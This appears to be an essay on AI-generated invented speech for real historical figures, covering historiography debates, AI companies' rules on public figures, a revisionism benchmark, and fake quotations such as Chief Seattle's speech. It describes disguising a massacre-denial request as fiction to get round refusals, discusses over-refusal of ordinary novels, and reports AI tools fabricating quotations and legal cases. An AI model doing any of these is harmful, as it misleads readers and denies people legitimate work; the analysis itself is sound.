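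Conti, in *Grenville on the Frontier*, thinks the historians made some strong criticisms and that Grenville qualified her claims until she had given them up. He defends the novel as a romance that rewrites a national myth, for which fidelity to the record was never the only aim. Grenville, however, told Koval (2011), in the interview *Kate Grenville*, that the affair was a storm in a teacup and that her critics had badly misrepresented her.

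Whoever was right about the interview, readers decide how much of a book to believe partly from what its author says outside it. Likewise, users judge a scene partly by any remark the model adds after it. If the model adds that the dialogue "captures how Nixon really felt", it is making a factual claim about Nixon based on lines it has just invented.

### People the archive barely records

Joubail instead criticizes Grenville for trusting the colonial archive too much. The colonizers made those records, so a note that carefully separates "from the sources" from "invented" can give the sources an authority they don't deserve. This is most serious when nearly everything known about a person comes from people who harmed her.

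Saidiya Hartman's essay *Venus in Two Acts* (2008) discusses two girls who died on the slave ship *Recovery*. In 1792 a London court tried the ship's captain, John Kimber, for murdering them and acquitted him. The trial left little record of one of the girls beyond the name Venus, which was presumably not her own. Hartman had written about the other girl in an earlier book but left Venus out. In the essay she describes the scene she had wanted to write, in which the two are friends and one comforts the other as she dies. She puts it in the conditional, as something she could have written, and explains that she did not write it because it went beyond the archive and she distrusted the consolation it offered.

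Hartman calls her method critical fabulation. She rearranges the elements of the recorded story and retells it from conflicting points of view, to weaken the official version and imagine what might have been said or done. She also refuses to fill the gaps or supply an ending. She therefore uses the conditional both to show that the scene is imagined and to keep reminding readers that nobody can recover what happened. If a user asks a model to give Venus a voice, it will tend to produce a fluent first-person monologue, which would lose that reminder even with a disclaimer on top.

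Speculative biographers also guess openly, but they are usually more willing to fill gaps. They often reason from people in similar circumstances. In *Shakespeare's Wife* (2007), Germaine Greer filled out Anne Hathaway's life with what local records show about other women in and around Stratford. Such a sentence might read, "Brewers' widows in the town often carried on the business, so she may have done the same." This is better than a bare "perhaps" because it gives readers a reason they can check. But the method can also go wrong by assuming that an individual was typical. Finlay accused Davis of this mistake, saying she imposed a general notion of calculating peasant women on Bertrande.

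A label matters more when there are fewer sources. An invented remark by Napoleon would sit alongside thousands of real ones that his biographers know, but an invented page about Venus could easily become the most detailed account of her on the web.

### Guidance for documentary makers

Film has no equivalent of the word "perhaps", so an actress playing Anne Hathaway either laughs or doesn't. Documentary makers have long faced this problem in reenactments, which audiences can generally recognize, but AI can now make invented footage that looks like a newsreel.

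The Archival Producers Alliance, whose members find and license historical material for documentaries, published *Best Practices for Use of Generative AI in Documentaries* in 2024. The Alliance encourages filmmakers to prefer real primary sources. If they use generated material, they should tell the audience, for example with a caption, a distinctive visual style or a line of narration. They should also keep records for colleagues of which shots are synthetic and how they were made. They should take extra care when simulating real people, including thinking about consent. The Alliance's main fear is that a synthetic shot will pass for archive footage in one film and another filmmaker will then reuse it as a historical source.

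The guidance addresses cases like *Roadrunner*, a 2021 documentary about the chef Anthony Bourdain. Its makers used software to imitate his voice speaking lines he had written but never recorded, and viewers learned about it from press interviews. The quotation was not invented, so a label for that scene would have to distinguish Bourdain's text from the synthetic voice.

### What survives when someone copies a paragraph

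Most of these devices depend on the rest of the book or film, so they don't work when someone copies one paragraph into a message or a web page, or cuts out a single shot.

| Device | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Conditional verbs | They stay, unless somebody trims the sentence |
| Author's note | It stays behind |
| Notes separating source from conjecture | A small number may remain, but the note itself is gone |
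| Typography | Plain text loses it; a screenshot keeps it but not the explanation of what it means |
| Declared imaginary narrator | It stays only if the narrator admits to being imaginary in that paragraph |
| Caption on a film shot | It stays if it is part of the picture for the whole shot; a notice in the credits is gone |

Conditional verbs work best, but they can't mark speech as invented when they appear inside it. If a writer has Curie tell her sister in a letter, "Perhaps I am tired of trains", readers will take the doubt as Curie's and still think she wrote the sentence. The writer has to express the doubt outside the quotation marks, or paraphrase without them, as in "Curie may have complained to her sister about the trains." A speculative biography loses little by paraphrasing, and there is no invented quotation for others to copy, but a novelist can't write a dinner scene that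 way.

In an imagined letter, the model can also put the label in the text itself. For example, Curie could remark in the first line that she is writing at the request of a stranger born a century after her. Anyone who copies only the second paragraph will still lose the label, so the model would have to repeat the joke in a long letter, and a user who wants a serious letter may not want it at all.

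## The case for restricting invented words, and the rules AI companies have set

No label reliably survives copying, so some people think a model shouldn't invent speech for real historical figures, or at least not for certain figures, in certain forms or for certain purposes. They don't mind if it discusses Napoleon or summarizes his letters.

### Why a model isn't just another novelist

Hilary Mantel published three novels about Thomas Cromwell, and anyone who suspects that a remark attributed to Cromwell comes from one of them can search the books. A model could write thousands of Cromwell scenes in a week, each different and nearly all in private conversations. If a line from one reaches the web, a researcher who looks for the earliest dated source, as Garson O'Toole does, will find only the first person who posted it, because there is no published novel to trace it to. This is probably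 the best argument for restriction, because it weakens the defence that anyone who wants to quote a line can check it first.

Models also imitate voices well. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, a model from 2020, on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions, then showed experts on his work his answer to each question among four from the model. The experts picked Dennett's answer 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. But they could compare five answers and knew that one was real. Someone who reads a single paragraph online has neither advantage, and today's models write far better than GPT-3.

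Publishers also review a novel before it reaches readers. They are an imperfect check, since one of them published Edmund Morris's *Dutch*, but a book also carries its author's name, so critics can challenge that author in public. Kate Grenville, for example, had to explain which parts of *The Secret River* came from the record. Nobody will ask for the same explanation from an anonymous user who posts an invented letter from Marie Curie.

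The last argument is that people can use fiction to get text a model would otherwise decline to write. Suppose a model declines to write an essay denying a massacre. The user can instead ask for a scene in which a colonial governor calmly explains to his aide, with figures, that the massacre never happened, and then remove the stage directions to get the essay.

Anthropic already reasons this way about weapons. Its system prompt for Claude Opus 5 tells Claude that a weapon specification is "the same artifact" even if the request calls it fictional (*Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5*, 2026; the page is translated, but the prompt is in English). The comparison only partly holds for invented quotations. Weapon instructions work even if everyone knows they came from a novel, whereas Curie's letter misleads only people who think she wrote it. The governor's speech is closer to the weapon instructions,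 because a good argument for denial can persuade readers who know that a character is making it.

### What Anthropic has told Claude

Anthropic's published prompts have included a two-part rule on real people since early 2025. In the part on creative writing, Anthropic tells Claude that it is happy to write about fictional characters but "avoids writing content involving real, named public figures". The other part covers persuasive writing that gives such people fictional quotes.

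| Prompt | Creative content about real public figures | Persuasive content with fictional quotes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.5, 22 October 2024 | No rule | No rule |
| Sonnet 3.7, 24 February 2025 | Avoid | Avoid, for "real public people or offices" |
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Avoid | Avoid, for "real public figures" |
| Opus 4.5, 18 January 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
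| Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | Kept, and joined to the other rule in one sentence | Kept |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Kept | Kept |
| Opus 5, 9 November 2026 | Kept | Kept |

In October 2024, Anthropic listed creative writing and role-play among the things Claude was happy to help with. Four months later, it had added the rule without giving a reason. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) suggests reading such prompts like warning signs, which hint that somebody once did something very stupid. That would imply that earlier versions of Claude had written things about public figures that Anthropic regretted, though the prompt alone can't confirm it.

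The rule has barely changed since. The one real cut came with the Claude 4 models, when Anthropic dropped the words "or offices". Read literally, the rule no longer covers an invented statement from the Treasury unless it names the secretary. Anthropic used the shorter wording for later models such as Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and still had it in the January 2026 version of the prompt for Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) merges the two sentences without changing their meaning. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), updated that November after the release of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, has the merged version too.

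None of these versions distinguishes between living and dead people. A literal reading covers Napoleon, who was a public figure by any ordinary standard, as well as Cromwell and perhaps Shakespeare's wife. But people often use "public figure" for someone now in public life, and the obvious worries about fake quotations concern politicians who still run for office. In its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic allows Claude to reproduce poems and song lyrics first published before 1929 but not later ones, yet it set no similar cut-off date for people.

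Other parts of the prompts support a more lenient reading. Since Opus 4.8, Anthropic has told Claude to decline only when helping would create a "concrete, specific risk of serious harm", and has added that merely edgy or playful requests don't qualify. A chapter in which Napoleon cheats at cards poses no such risk. Anthropic also states that Claude "NEVER" writes sexual content about minors and "does not" write malicious code, but only that it "avoids" content about real public figures, which sounds more like a preference than a ban. A model that considered all of this would probably write the Napoleon chapter but hesitate to write one about a sitting senator. If it gave the specific sentence about public figures more weight than the general one about harm, it could refuse both.

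A user who gets a refusal may not learn why. In the Opus 4.8 prompt, Anthropic told Claude not to attribute its behaviour to its system prompt, on the grounds that people can't see the prompt and find such statements confusing. A novelist could therefore conclude that a refusal reflects the model's own judgment of her scene, when it actually follows from an instruction she could have looked up.

The rule also has a limited reach. Anthropic says these prompts apply to its website and mobile apps but not to the API, which other businesses use to build products on Claude. A company selling a writing tool for novelists can leave the sentence out. The same model may therefore treat the same request differently in different products, and someone who wants invented quotations for a bad purpose can choose the product with the loosest instructions.

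### What other companies restrict

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, ruled out helping people manipulate politics by misleadingly impersonating public officials, but allowed general persuasive political content, including creative work. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganizes the document and bases its guidance on five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation and harm minimization and honesty among the others. When its instructions don't cover a case, a model should use judgment within boundaries that OpenAI sets. A user who asks for a chapter about Napoleon has made her intent clear, so this approach gives the model much more freedom by default than Anthropic's sentence does.

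Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy (December 2024) forbids users to impersonate a person, "living or dead", without explicit disclosure and in order to deceive. Google allows for exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds. The rule clearly covers the dead, whereas Anthropic leaves that question open, and it doesn't restrict novels. Its weakness is that it depends on the user's intent, which the model often can't determine.

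Character.AI, where people create chatbots and talk to one another's creations, has hosted many versions of Einstein and Napoleon. The company prohibits impersonation, and every chat includes a notice telling users to treat what the character says as fiction. In October 2024 a father found a chatbot on the site with the name and photograph of his daughter, Jennifer Ann Crecente, who was murdered in 2006. Character.AI removed it and said that it broke the impersonation policy. In practice, the company puts its general notice on chatbots of famous dead people, but it removed one of a private person after her family objected.

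### Sora 2 and Martin Luther King Jr.

When OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, with an app for sharing the clips, its rules protected living people but not the dead. Living people had to opt in by recording a "cameo" of their face and voice, and they could decide who was allowed to use it. OpenAI blocked videos of living public figures who hadn't done this, but allowed videos of historical figures even though they couldn't consent.

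Users soon made videos of dead celebrities and political leaders. One showed Martin Luther King Jr. making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. Zelda Williams, daughter of the actor Robin Williams, publicly asked people to stop sending her videos of her father, and King's daughter Bernice said the same about hers. OpenAI at first let representatives of "recently deceased" public figures ask it to block the figures' likenesses, a rule that did not clearly cover King, who died in 1968.

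Bernice King then contacted OpenAI on behalf of the King estate. On 16 October, a little over two weeks after the launch, OpenAI and the estate announced that the company had paused all videos of King while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. They acknowledged strong free speech interests in depicting such people, but OpenAI now held that public figures and their families should have the final say over how their likenesses are used. Representatives and estates could ask OpenAI not to depict a person.

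This quick restriction had little to do with the factual record. Nobody would have mistaken the monkey noises for history. A dignified clip in which King endorses some present-day policy would have been far more likely to mislead people, and less likely to draw a complaint about disrespect. The opt-out also requires someone to use it. King has an estate with lawyers, but nobody holds the rights to Napoleon, and the girl called Venus in Saidiya Hartman's essay left no known family.

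Control by families can even lead writers to invent more. For the film *Selma* (2014), director Ava DuVernay wrote new speeches for King in his style because the estate had already licensed the real ones to another production. Two rules in the Fable 5.1 prompt could leave a writer worse off. Anthropic tells Claude not to reproduce passages from books and to avoid creative content about real public figures. Under a strict reading, a novelist who wants Curie to speak may get neither a paragraph from a modern edition of her letters nor an invented one.

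### A test of revisionist requests

Models' instructions are easier to establish than how often models refuse to write fiction about real people, or which people they refuse to write about. A researcher could test this fairly easily by requesting the same scene with Napoleon, Nixon and a sitting senator as the lead, both in the app and through the API. The most similar large test concerns false accounts of history.

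In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) present HistoricalMisinfo, a collection of 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, almost all from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. For each event they wrote two short accounts, one giving the mainstream scholarly view and one giving a distortion that a government or movement has promoted. One entry is the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, when a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals. Soviet officials either kept quiet about it or called it a minor industrial accident.

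Another model wrote eleven kinds of request about each event, including a plain question, a museum label, a newspaper article, a commemorative speech and a social media post. The researchers gave the resulting 5,500 prompts to five small and medium-sized models. They then ran a second set in the same formats that told the models to adopt the revisionist version. Three models, including the one that had written the prompts, judged by majority vote whether each answer was closer to the factual account.

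Depending on the model, 11% to 32% of answers to neutral prompts failed this test, and 81% to 97% failed when the prompt asked for revisionism. The failure rate of Grok-3-mini, the most accurate of the five models on neutral prompts, rose from 11% to 84%. The exact figures depend on the judge. For GPT-4.1-mini under revisionist prompts, two judges put the failure rate at about 72% and the third put it at 90%. But all three found that every model failed on most revisionist prompts.

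The neutral figures include fabrications as well as propaganda, so they shouldn't be read as the rate at which models repeat propaganda. In the researchers' example, a model asked for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957 described a dam that burst and killed hundreds of people. The model invented that story, which no government had promoted. Ortu and colleagues also wrote the reference accounts without direct help from historians, and they describe their scores as comparisons between two accounts rather than final verdicts.

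The revisionist prompts are a simpler test of whether a model follows instructions. The judges could also mark down an answer that neutrally gives the opposing view, as requested, without stating which account is correct, though a student preparing the other side of a debate might want such an answer.

None of the eleven formats is a novel, a script or an imagined letter, so the results don't show how a model handles the governor's speech, or whether readers would believe it. They do somewhat weaken the argument about cover. The models in this study wrote the false newspaper article when asked for it outright, so a propagandist using one of them wouldn't need to disguise the request as a play, and a rule limited to fiction wouldn't have stopped him. Disguising a request as fiction helps only when a model refuses the plain request, and the leading models of late 2026, which are much more capable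 than the five tested, may refuse more often.

### Ordinary novels and the word "persuasive"

The main objection to restriction is that it would mostly stop harmless work. Applied strictly, Anthropic's sentence about creative content would have Claude refuse to write anything like *War and Peace* or *Wolf Hall*, or any school play about Lincoln. Claude would even have to refuse a speculative novelist who labels every invention and contradicts nothing in the sources. Developers call refusing harmless requests over-refusal, and they try to measure it.

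In its safety tests of Opus 5, Anthropic found one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models. It also found that the safety instructions in the app's system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the API with no system prompt. These results suggest that a system prompt can change what a model does without making it useless, but they don't show that the sentence about public figures is harmless. Over-refusal tests average over many kinds of request, and novelists writing about Cromwell would account for a tiny share of any general test, so a model could refuse all of them and still score very well.

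Defenders of restriction can answer by giving up the broad rule and keeping the narrow one against persuasive content with fictional quotes. The narrow rule still allows persuasion, since in the same prompts Anthropic tells Claude to write the best case for almost any political position, even one Claude strongly disagrees with. So Claude can write a speech in favour of a tax cut, but it shouldn't make Lincoln support the cut with a sentence he never said. The false quotation uses Lincoln's authority to persuade readers, which only works if they think he said it. Most supporters of writing freely could accept this rule, since an invented quotation in an opinion column isn't presented as fiction.

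The narrow part of Anthropic's rule mostly covers deception, which a requirement to be honest would forbid anyway. The real restriction on fiction is the broad part, which is much harder to defend for people like Napoleon.

"Persuasive" is still difficult to apply. Plenty of good historical fiction is meant to change minds. A play in which Nixon explains himself sympathetically may be very persuasive, and a satirist who has a politician confess his real motives is making a case. If "persuasive" covers these, the narrow rule becomes nearly as broad as the other one. A more workable test would be whether the writing depends on readers believing that the quotation is real. A campaign leaflet with a made-up Nixon quotation depends on that belief, while the play can move an audience that knows a playwright wrote the lines.

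Even so, a rule about persuasion would miss many of the cases that worry people who care about the record. Curie's letter to her sister about the trains isn't meant to persuade anyone, but it is a convincing imitation of a document, and someone may copy it in good faith. A restriction aimed at that risk would depend on the text's form rather than its purpose. It might stop a model from adding archive numbers, imitation letterheads or fake citations to invented documents, while leaving novelists free to write whatever dialogue they like for Napoleon.

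## Have invented words entered the factual record?

People were mistaking invented quotations for real ones long before language models existed, and researchers have traced several to the people who made them up. Some had reached textbooks, a standard dictionary of quotations and a book by a future vice president of the United States. These mistakes usually began when someone cut a credit or the end of a sentence, rather than through forgery, and the people who quoted the line afterwards saw no reason to doubt it.

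### The speech Chief Seattle never gave

Chief Seattle is now famous for a speech that a screenwriter named Ted Perry wrote for a film about ecology. It includes the line "the earth does not belong to man" and a question about how anyone can buy or sell the sky. Seattle, a leader of the Duwamish and Suquamish peoples of Puget Sound, in what is now Washington State, did give a speech in 1854 or 1855, more than a century before Perry wrote his. He was addressing Isaac Stevens, the territory's first governor, who wanted his people's land.

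Abruzzi (1999), in *The Real Chief Seattle Was Not a Spiritual Ecologist*, describes the speech as a work of fiction that kept changing, and Clark (1985), in *Thus Spoke Chief Seattle*, followed its trail through archives and magazines. Together with later accounts, they give this sequence:

| Date | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| October 1887 | Henry A. Smith, a doctor and poet | Published what he said was the chief's speech in a Seattle newspaper, more than thirty years after the event |
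| 1932 | John M. Rich, a pamphleteer | Reprinted it and apparently added the ending, "There is no death. Only a change of worlds" |
| 1969 | William Arrowsmith, a classicist | Modernized the wording |
| Winter of 1971–72 | Ted Perry | Wrote a largely new speech for the film *Home* |
| 1972 | The film's producers | Added lines about God and left out Perry's credit |
| November 1972 | The magazine *Environmental Action* | Printed a version of the text |
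| 1991 | Susan Jeffers, an illustrator | Published it as a children's book, with the words credited to Chief Seattle |

Even the 1887 text may be mostly invention. The official record of the treaty council where many books place the speech contains only two short statements by Seattle, both friendly to the Americans. Clark didn't find Smith among the listed witnesses, and he judged Smith's version "Not proven". Rich reported that Smith had vouched for the speech on his deathbed, but Rich got this from a man who had heard it while another person was dying. Abruzzi adds that an interpreter put the chief's words into Chinook Jargon, a trading language of about 300 words, which could hardly have conveyed Smith's Victorian imagery.

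There is no such doubt about the film version. Kerr's *Oft-quoted "Speech" of Chief Seattle a Myth* reports that Perry was in the crowd when Arrowsmith read his text on the first Earth Day in 1970. The Southern Baptist Radio and Television Commission had hired Perry to write about pollution, and Seattle's Museum of History and Industry says the producer wanted a distinguished Indian chief to express concern about it. Perry wrote a speech for a character called Seattle and expected a credit. Scull's *Chief Seattle, er, Professor Perry speaks* reports that he never meant anyone to attribute it to the real man.

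The speech was no longer identified as fiction once the producers removed the words "written by" from the credits, before any viewer saw the film. Abruzzi reports that this led Perry to break with the Commission. The character already had the chief's name, and the film apparently presented the words as a letter from the chief to President Franklin Pierce. The first audience therefore saw what looked like a signed historical document, with no other author credited.

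Clark traced how the text then spread. The newsletter *Wildlife Omnibus* took it from *Environmental Action*, which got it from the Seattle Friends of the Earth, who had seen it in the Seattle Public Library. Nobody at the library knew anything about such a document, and none of the others named Perry or the film as the source.

By 1985 the National Archives, the Smithsonian Institution and the Library of Congress were getting regular requests for the original of Chief Seattle's letter to President Pierce. Clark, who worked at the National Archives, pointed out that a letter from an Indian leader to the president would have gone through the local agent, the territorial superintendent, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs and the Secretary of the Interior. He found no trace of it in the government's files from the 1850s or in Pierce's papers, and concluded that someone had made it up, though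 he didn't know who. The letter opens with the same sentence as the script reprinted in Perry (1972), *Chief Seattle's Speech*, and came from that script, which was written about thirteen years before Clark's search.

The text also contained clear signs that the words were not Seattle's. The speaker says he has seen a thousand buffaloes rotting on the prairie, shot from a passing train. Seattle lived more than a thousand miles from the Great Plains, and he died in 1866, three years before the transcontinental railroad was finished. The speaker also mentions the cry of the whippoorwill, a bird not found in the Northwest.

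Few people seem to have noticed that the words were invented. The mythologist Joseph Campbell used the speech in *The Power of Myth* in 1988, and Al Gore quoted it in *Earth in the Balance* in 1992. Abruzzi found it in two environmental science textbooks. Jeffers's picture book reached number five on the New York Times list of nonfiction bestsellers and, according to Snopes, sold 280,000 copies in its first six months. When a reporter challenged her about the text, Jeffers replied that she didn't know what the chief had said, but that what mattered was that Native Americans had lived by this philosophy.

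The scholar Rudolf Kaiser had already published the history of the speech attributed to Chief Seattle in 1987. Newsweek brought that history to a much larger audience in 1992, in an article reposted as Synaptic's *Just Too Good to Be True*. The article noted that the organizers of Earth Day had just asked religious leaders around the world to read the speech. Goetzman (2009) was still complaining in *Chief Seattle's Famous Misquote* that the myth persisted.

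Some people kept using the words after learning who wrote them. Scull describes a 1998 workshop handbook that acknowledges Perry's role and then has participants read the speech and report back to Chief Seattle. He asks what the exercise would be like if they reported to Ted Perry instead.

The film version also displaced the older one. Smith's text is doubtful evidence, but it is the only detailed account by someone who may have been there. In it, the chief complains that the white man's God is partial, and that the two races are distinct and must remain so. A passage the producers added to Perry's script contradicts this by having him declare that both peoples have the same God. Scull thinks environmentalists who quote Perry are suppressing an indictment of colonialism in favour of something they find easier to like.

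### A biographer's summary and some film dialogue

The best-known line attributed to Voltaire comes from a biography, *The Friends of Voltaire* (1906), by Evelyn Beatrice Hall, who wrote as S. G. Tallentyre. Hall was describing his reaction when the Paris authorities burned a book by the philosopher Helvétius. According to the quotation site WIST, this happened in 1759, and Voltaire didn't think much of the book but thought burning it was unjustified. Hall put his view in the first person and in quotation marks, as a promise to "defend to the death your right to say it". Check Your Fact's *Did Voltaire Say, 'I May Disapprove Of What You Say* (2019) gives the rest of her sentence as "was his attitude now".

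Those four words were the only framing. A marker should be most likely to survive when it is in the same sentence as the quotation, as this one was, but people still cut it. Student Activism (2015) recounts that Hall later wrote that she hadn't meant to imply that Voltaire used the quoted words verbatim. She could have prevented the confusion by leaving out the quotation marks and writing that Voltaire disapproved of the book but would have defended its author's right to publish it.

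*Bartlett's Familiar Quotations* then attributed the line to a letter that Voltaire wrote on 6 February 1770. In *Voltaire's quote?*, Shapiro (2006), who was then editing a rival dictionary for Yale, found that the editors had misread another dictionary of quotations, and that the line is not in that letter or anywhere else in Voltaire's writings. A careful reader who looked the line up in *Bartlett's* would therefore have become more confident that Voltaire wrote it. The blogger at Student Activism admits to having once "corrected" people with a different version, supposedly from a 1770 letter, which was also false.

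In Disney's *Pollyanna* (1960), the heroine wears a locket with a saying attributed to Abraham Lincoln, that people who look for the bad in mankind will surely find it. David Swift, who wrote and directed the film, made it up. To publicize the film, the studio produced thousands of replica lockets with the line and Lincoln's name inside. Cline, who directs the Walt Disney Archives, writes in *Glad Tidings* that Swift came across one in a gift shop on a family holiday and phoned the studio, which recalled all but about 800. Holt (2002), in *Toon Talk*, adds that the film's young star, Hayley Mills, had also believed the quotation was real.

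Disney's merchandisers worked for the company that made the film and still mistook its invented line for a real quotation. Swift was lucky that the line was on a product he could recall, since nobody can recall a web page once other people have copied it. He could have avoided the problem by attributing the remark to Pollyanna's father, and the scene would have worked about as well.

Emma Thompson's screenplay for *Sense and Sensibility* (1995) gives the fictional Marianne Dashwood the line "To love is to burn, to be on fire", which isn't in Jane Austen's novel. In *No, Jane Austen did not write that*, Brewton surveyed 65 websites that credit the line to Austen. Social media made up 62% of them and sites devoted to quotations another 12%. Brewton also found the line in a book, *Jane Austen Quotes and Facts*, and on an apron for $25.55. Thompson hadn't attributed the words to a real person.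 Viewers, or people who had never seen the film, credited them to the famous author of the book instead of the screenwriter.

A line about happiness being a gift, which Douglas McGrath wrote for his 2002 film of *Nicholas Nickleby*, appears under Dickens's name on at least 104 sites. Two professors had put it on their university homepages.

A closer match to docudrama is *Shadowlands*, a film about the writer C. S. Lewis. The screenwriter, William Nicholson, wrote the line "We read to know that we're not alone" for Lewis's character. *Fake facts and favourite sayings*, an Oxford University Press post about its dictionary of quotations, reports that people almost universally attribute the line to Lewis himself. Nobody had to add Lewis's name to the line, because his character says it in the film. Any line a model writes for Nixon in a scene about his resignation would likewise already have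 Nixon's name attached.

### Resurrected philosophers and founders

AI video has made it easier for invented words to enter the factual record, because viewers now see and hear the person saying them. On 30 November 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact examined a widely shared clip that appeared to show the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who died in 1975, lecturing on totalitarianism. According to Full Fact's *AI video of philosopher Hannah Arendt shared online* (2026), AI had generated the clip. The creator said that Arendt's book *The Origins of Totalitarianism* had inspired the script, which was "a dramatized synthesis in her voice", not a direct quotation.

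Hall did almost exactly this to Voltaire, except that she had only quotation marks to suggest that he had spoken. The clip's creator was candid, but it still spread widely enough to need a fact check. If the explanation was in the text accompanying the original upload, it would not have carried over when someone downloaded the clip and reposted it.

Videos of the American founders are more openly political. Rabey (2026), in *Founding Fathers change their minds, lose their fingers in AI videos*, describes one President Trump posted in which Trump walks George Washington through a finished White House ballroom and thanks him for his ideas. Nobody is likely to cite that video as history, but people might cite the broadcaster Glenn Beck's "George AI", because Beck says it draws only on founding-era documents and always gives its sources. The real Washington warned against permanent alliances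 with foreign nations in his 1796 Farewell Address, but Beck's version approves of America's alliance with Israel and of the war the two countries launched against Iran.

Unlike a disclaimer, a promise of sources invites viewers to treat the answers as Washington's. Some of the answers may follow from his writings. But he had no opinion on Iran, and a guess at what he would have said isn't evidence, even if it comes with a list of eighteenth-century documents.

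The conservative media organization PragerU worked with the White House on a series of videos featuring AI versions of the founders, including Mercy Otis Warren, a writer who opposed the Constitution in its original form. On its blog, the marketing firm Winsome Marketing complains that the video replaces her fierce criticism with patriotic platitudes she never expressed. The firm isn't much of an authority on Warren, but her writings are in print, so anyone can check the claim. Invented quotations of this kind are hard to notice because they are so bland. Viewers who first learn about Warren from the video will be misled into thinking she held the conventional opinions of her day or ours.

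In April 2023 the German weekly *Die Aktuelle* also published an interview with the racing driver Michael Schumacher in which a chatbot had written his answers. His family has kept him out of public view since a skiing accident in 2013, and the cover advertised the interview as his first. The cover hinted at the invention by calling the interview deceptively real, and the article eventually admitted it. The publisher apologized and dismissed the editor within days. The editors knew a chatbot had written the answers, so this was closer to a hoax than to a case of someone unknowingly copying invented words. People exposed it quickly because Schumacher's relatives and lawyers follow what the press prints about him.

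### Quotations that passed five rounds of editing

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and truth, shows that false quotations can reach print even when nobody intends to write fiction. In May 2026, five days after the book came out, a New York Times reporter phoned to ask about a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Two days later the story was on the newspaper's front page. In the end, 26 quotations in the book failed checking, including one that credited the journalist Kara Swisher with something she had never said.

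These were fabrications. Rosenbaum had asked AI for help with real material, organizing research and refining language, and he thinks it sometimes "fixed" quotations it could improve. But once the words were in the manuscript, they went through the same checks that an invented letter from Marie Curie would. The book had five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and editors and proofreaders questioned citations. As Rosenbaum tells it, they caught obvious errors, such as dead links and false reference numbers, but missed some that read smoothly.

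Courts have had similar trouble. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited and quoted decisions ChatGPT had made up. The opposing lawyers had looked for the cases and couldn't find them, but most books don't have an opponent checking their sources.

Rosenbaum's quotations were never presented as fiction, so his experience doesn't show that fiction enters the factual record. It does weaken the idea that professional editing will catch fiction that is no longer labeled as fiction. His editors could question a living author, and at least one of the people he quoted could have told them in a single email whether the words were hers. Editors can't check a quotation that way with someone who has died, such as Curie.

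### What the leaked lines have in common

An invented line that enters the factual record makes sense on its own. Readers can enjoy the thought that love is like burning without knowing who Marianne Dashwood is. Perry's speech is unusually long, at about 1,200 words, but people quote excerpts, and Abruzzi found some on T-shirts and buttons.

The Oxford post contains something close to a controlled comparison. The Canadian writer Laurence J. Peter added his own comments to other people's quotations. After a remark by Bertrand Russell about leisure, he wrote "The time you enjoy wasting is not wasted time", which people now often credit to Russell. On the same page he added "so that you can drink coffee on your own time" to a saying of Aristotle's about leisure, and nobody attributes those words to Aristotle. Since Peter wrote both comments and they appeared together, the difference must be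 in the wording. The first is a complete and flattering maxim, while the second is only the end of a sentence and mentions coffee, which Aristotle never drank.

Invented lines that enter the factual record also tend to please the people who repeat them. The Newsweek article quotes someone who enjoyed the Seattle speech but thought it "seemed too perfect". Perry asked why people were so willing to accept a text like his once it was attributed to a Native American. A famous name adds authority, and GBH (2017) compares names like Churchill and Oscar Wilde to brands that guarantee the quality of a saying.

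Invented quotations are often easier to read than the person's real words. *On Fake Hannah Arendt Quotations* (Berkowitz, 2024) examines a passage about constant lying that spread on social media under Arendt's name. Someone had apparently reworked an answer from her last public interview, in 1973, into a version less than half as long. Arendt's own sentences tend to be long and wandering, and Berkowitz sees an impulse to simplify and market her in the new version. Asking a model for a short, powerful statement in Arendt's style would push it toward the same kind of simplification.

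A false quotation can spread even if it sounds wrong to an expert. It seems that it only has to fit the person's reputation among people who haven't read much by them. In February 2017 the Republican National Committee tweeted an adage that what counts is the life in your years, and attributed it to Lincoln. GBH notes that it didn't sound much like him, and that Garson O'Toole had traced it to an advertisement for a 1947 book on ageing. Perry's speech also spread despite its buffaloes and train.

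Many invented quotations that have entered the factual record resemble something the person really did or believed. Voltaire did object to the burning of Helvétius's book, Arendt did say that people who hear constant lies end up believing nothing, and Chief Seattle did address the governor. Someone who checks quickly will find the real event or opinion and may stop there. A novelist who keeps her inventions consistent with the sources therefore makes them more likely to be mistaken for fact.

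Careless copying explains more of these cases than deceit. The film producers who dropped Perry's credit may not have meant to fool anyone, and Disney's merchandisers and Austen's admirers certainly didn't. This weakens the defence that blame lies with whoever removes the frame, because in most of these chains it is hard to find anyone who decided to mislead. It also means authors could sometimes have prevented the error easily, as Hall and Swift could have, though Perry expected a credit and depended on someone else to print it.

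### The fiction nobody counts

These cases don't show how often invented words enter the factual record. Nearly all of them were found because someone noticed a suspicious quotation and traced it to its source, and nobody tracks all the invented lines that people enjoyed in a cinema and then forgot.

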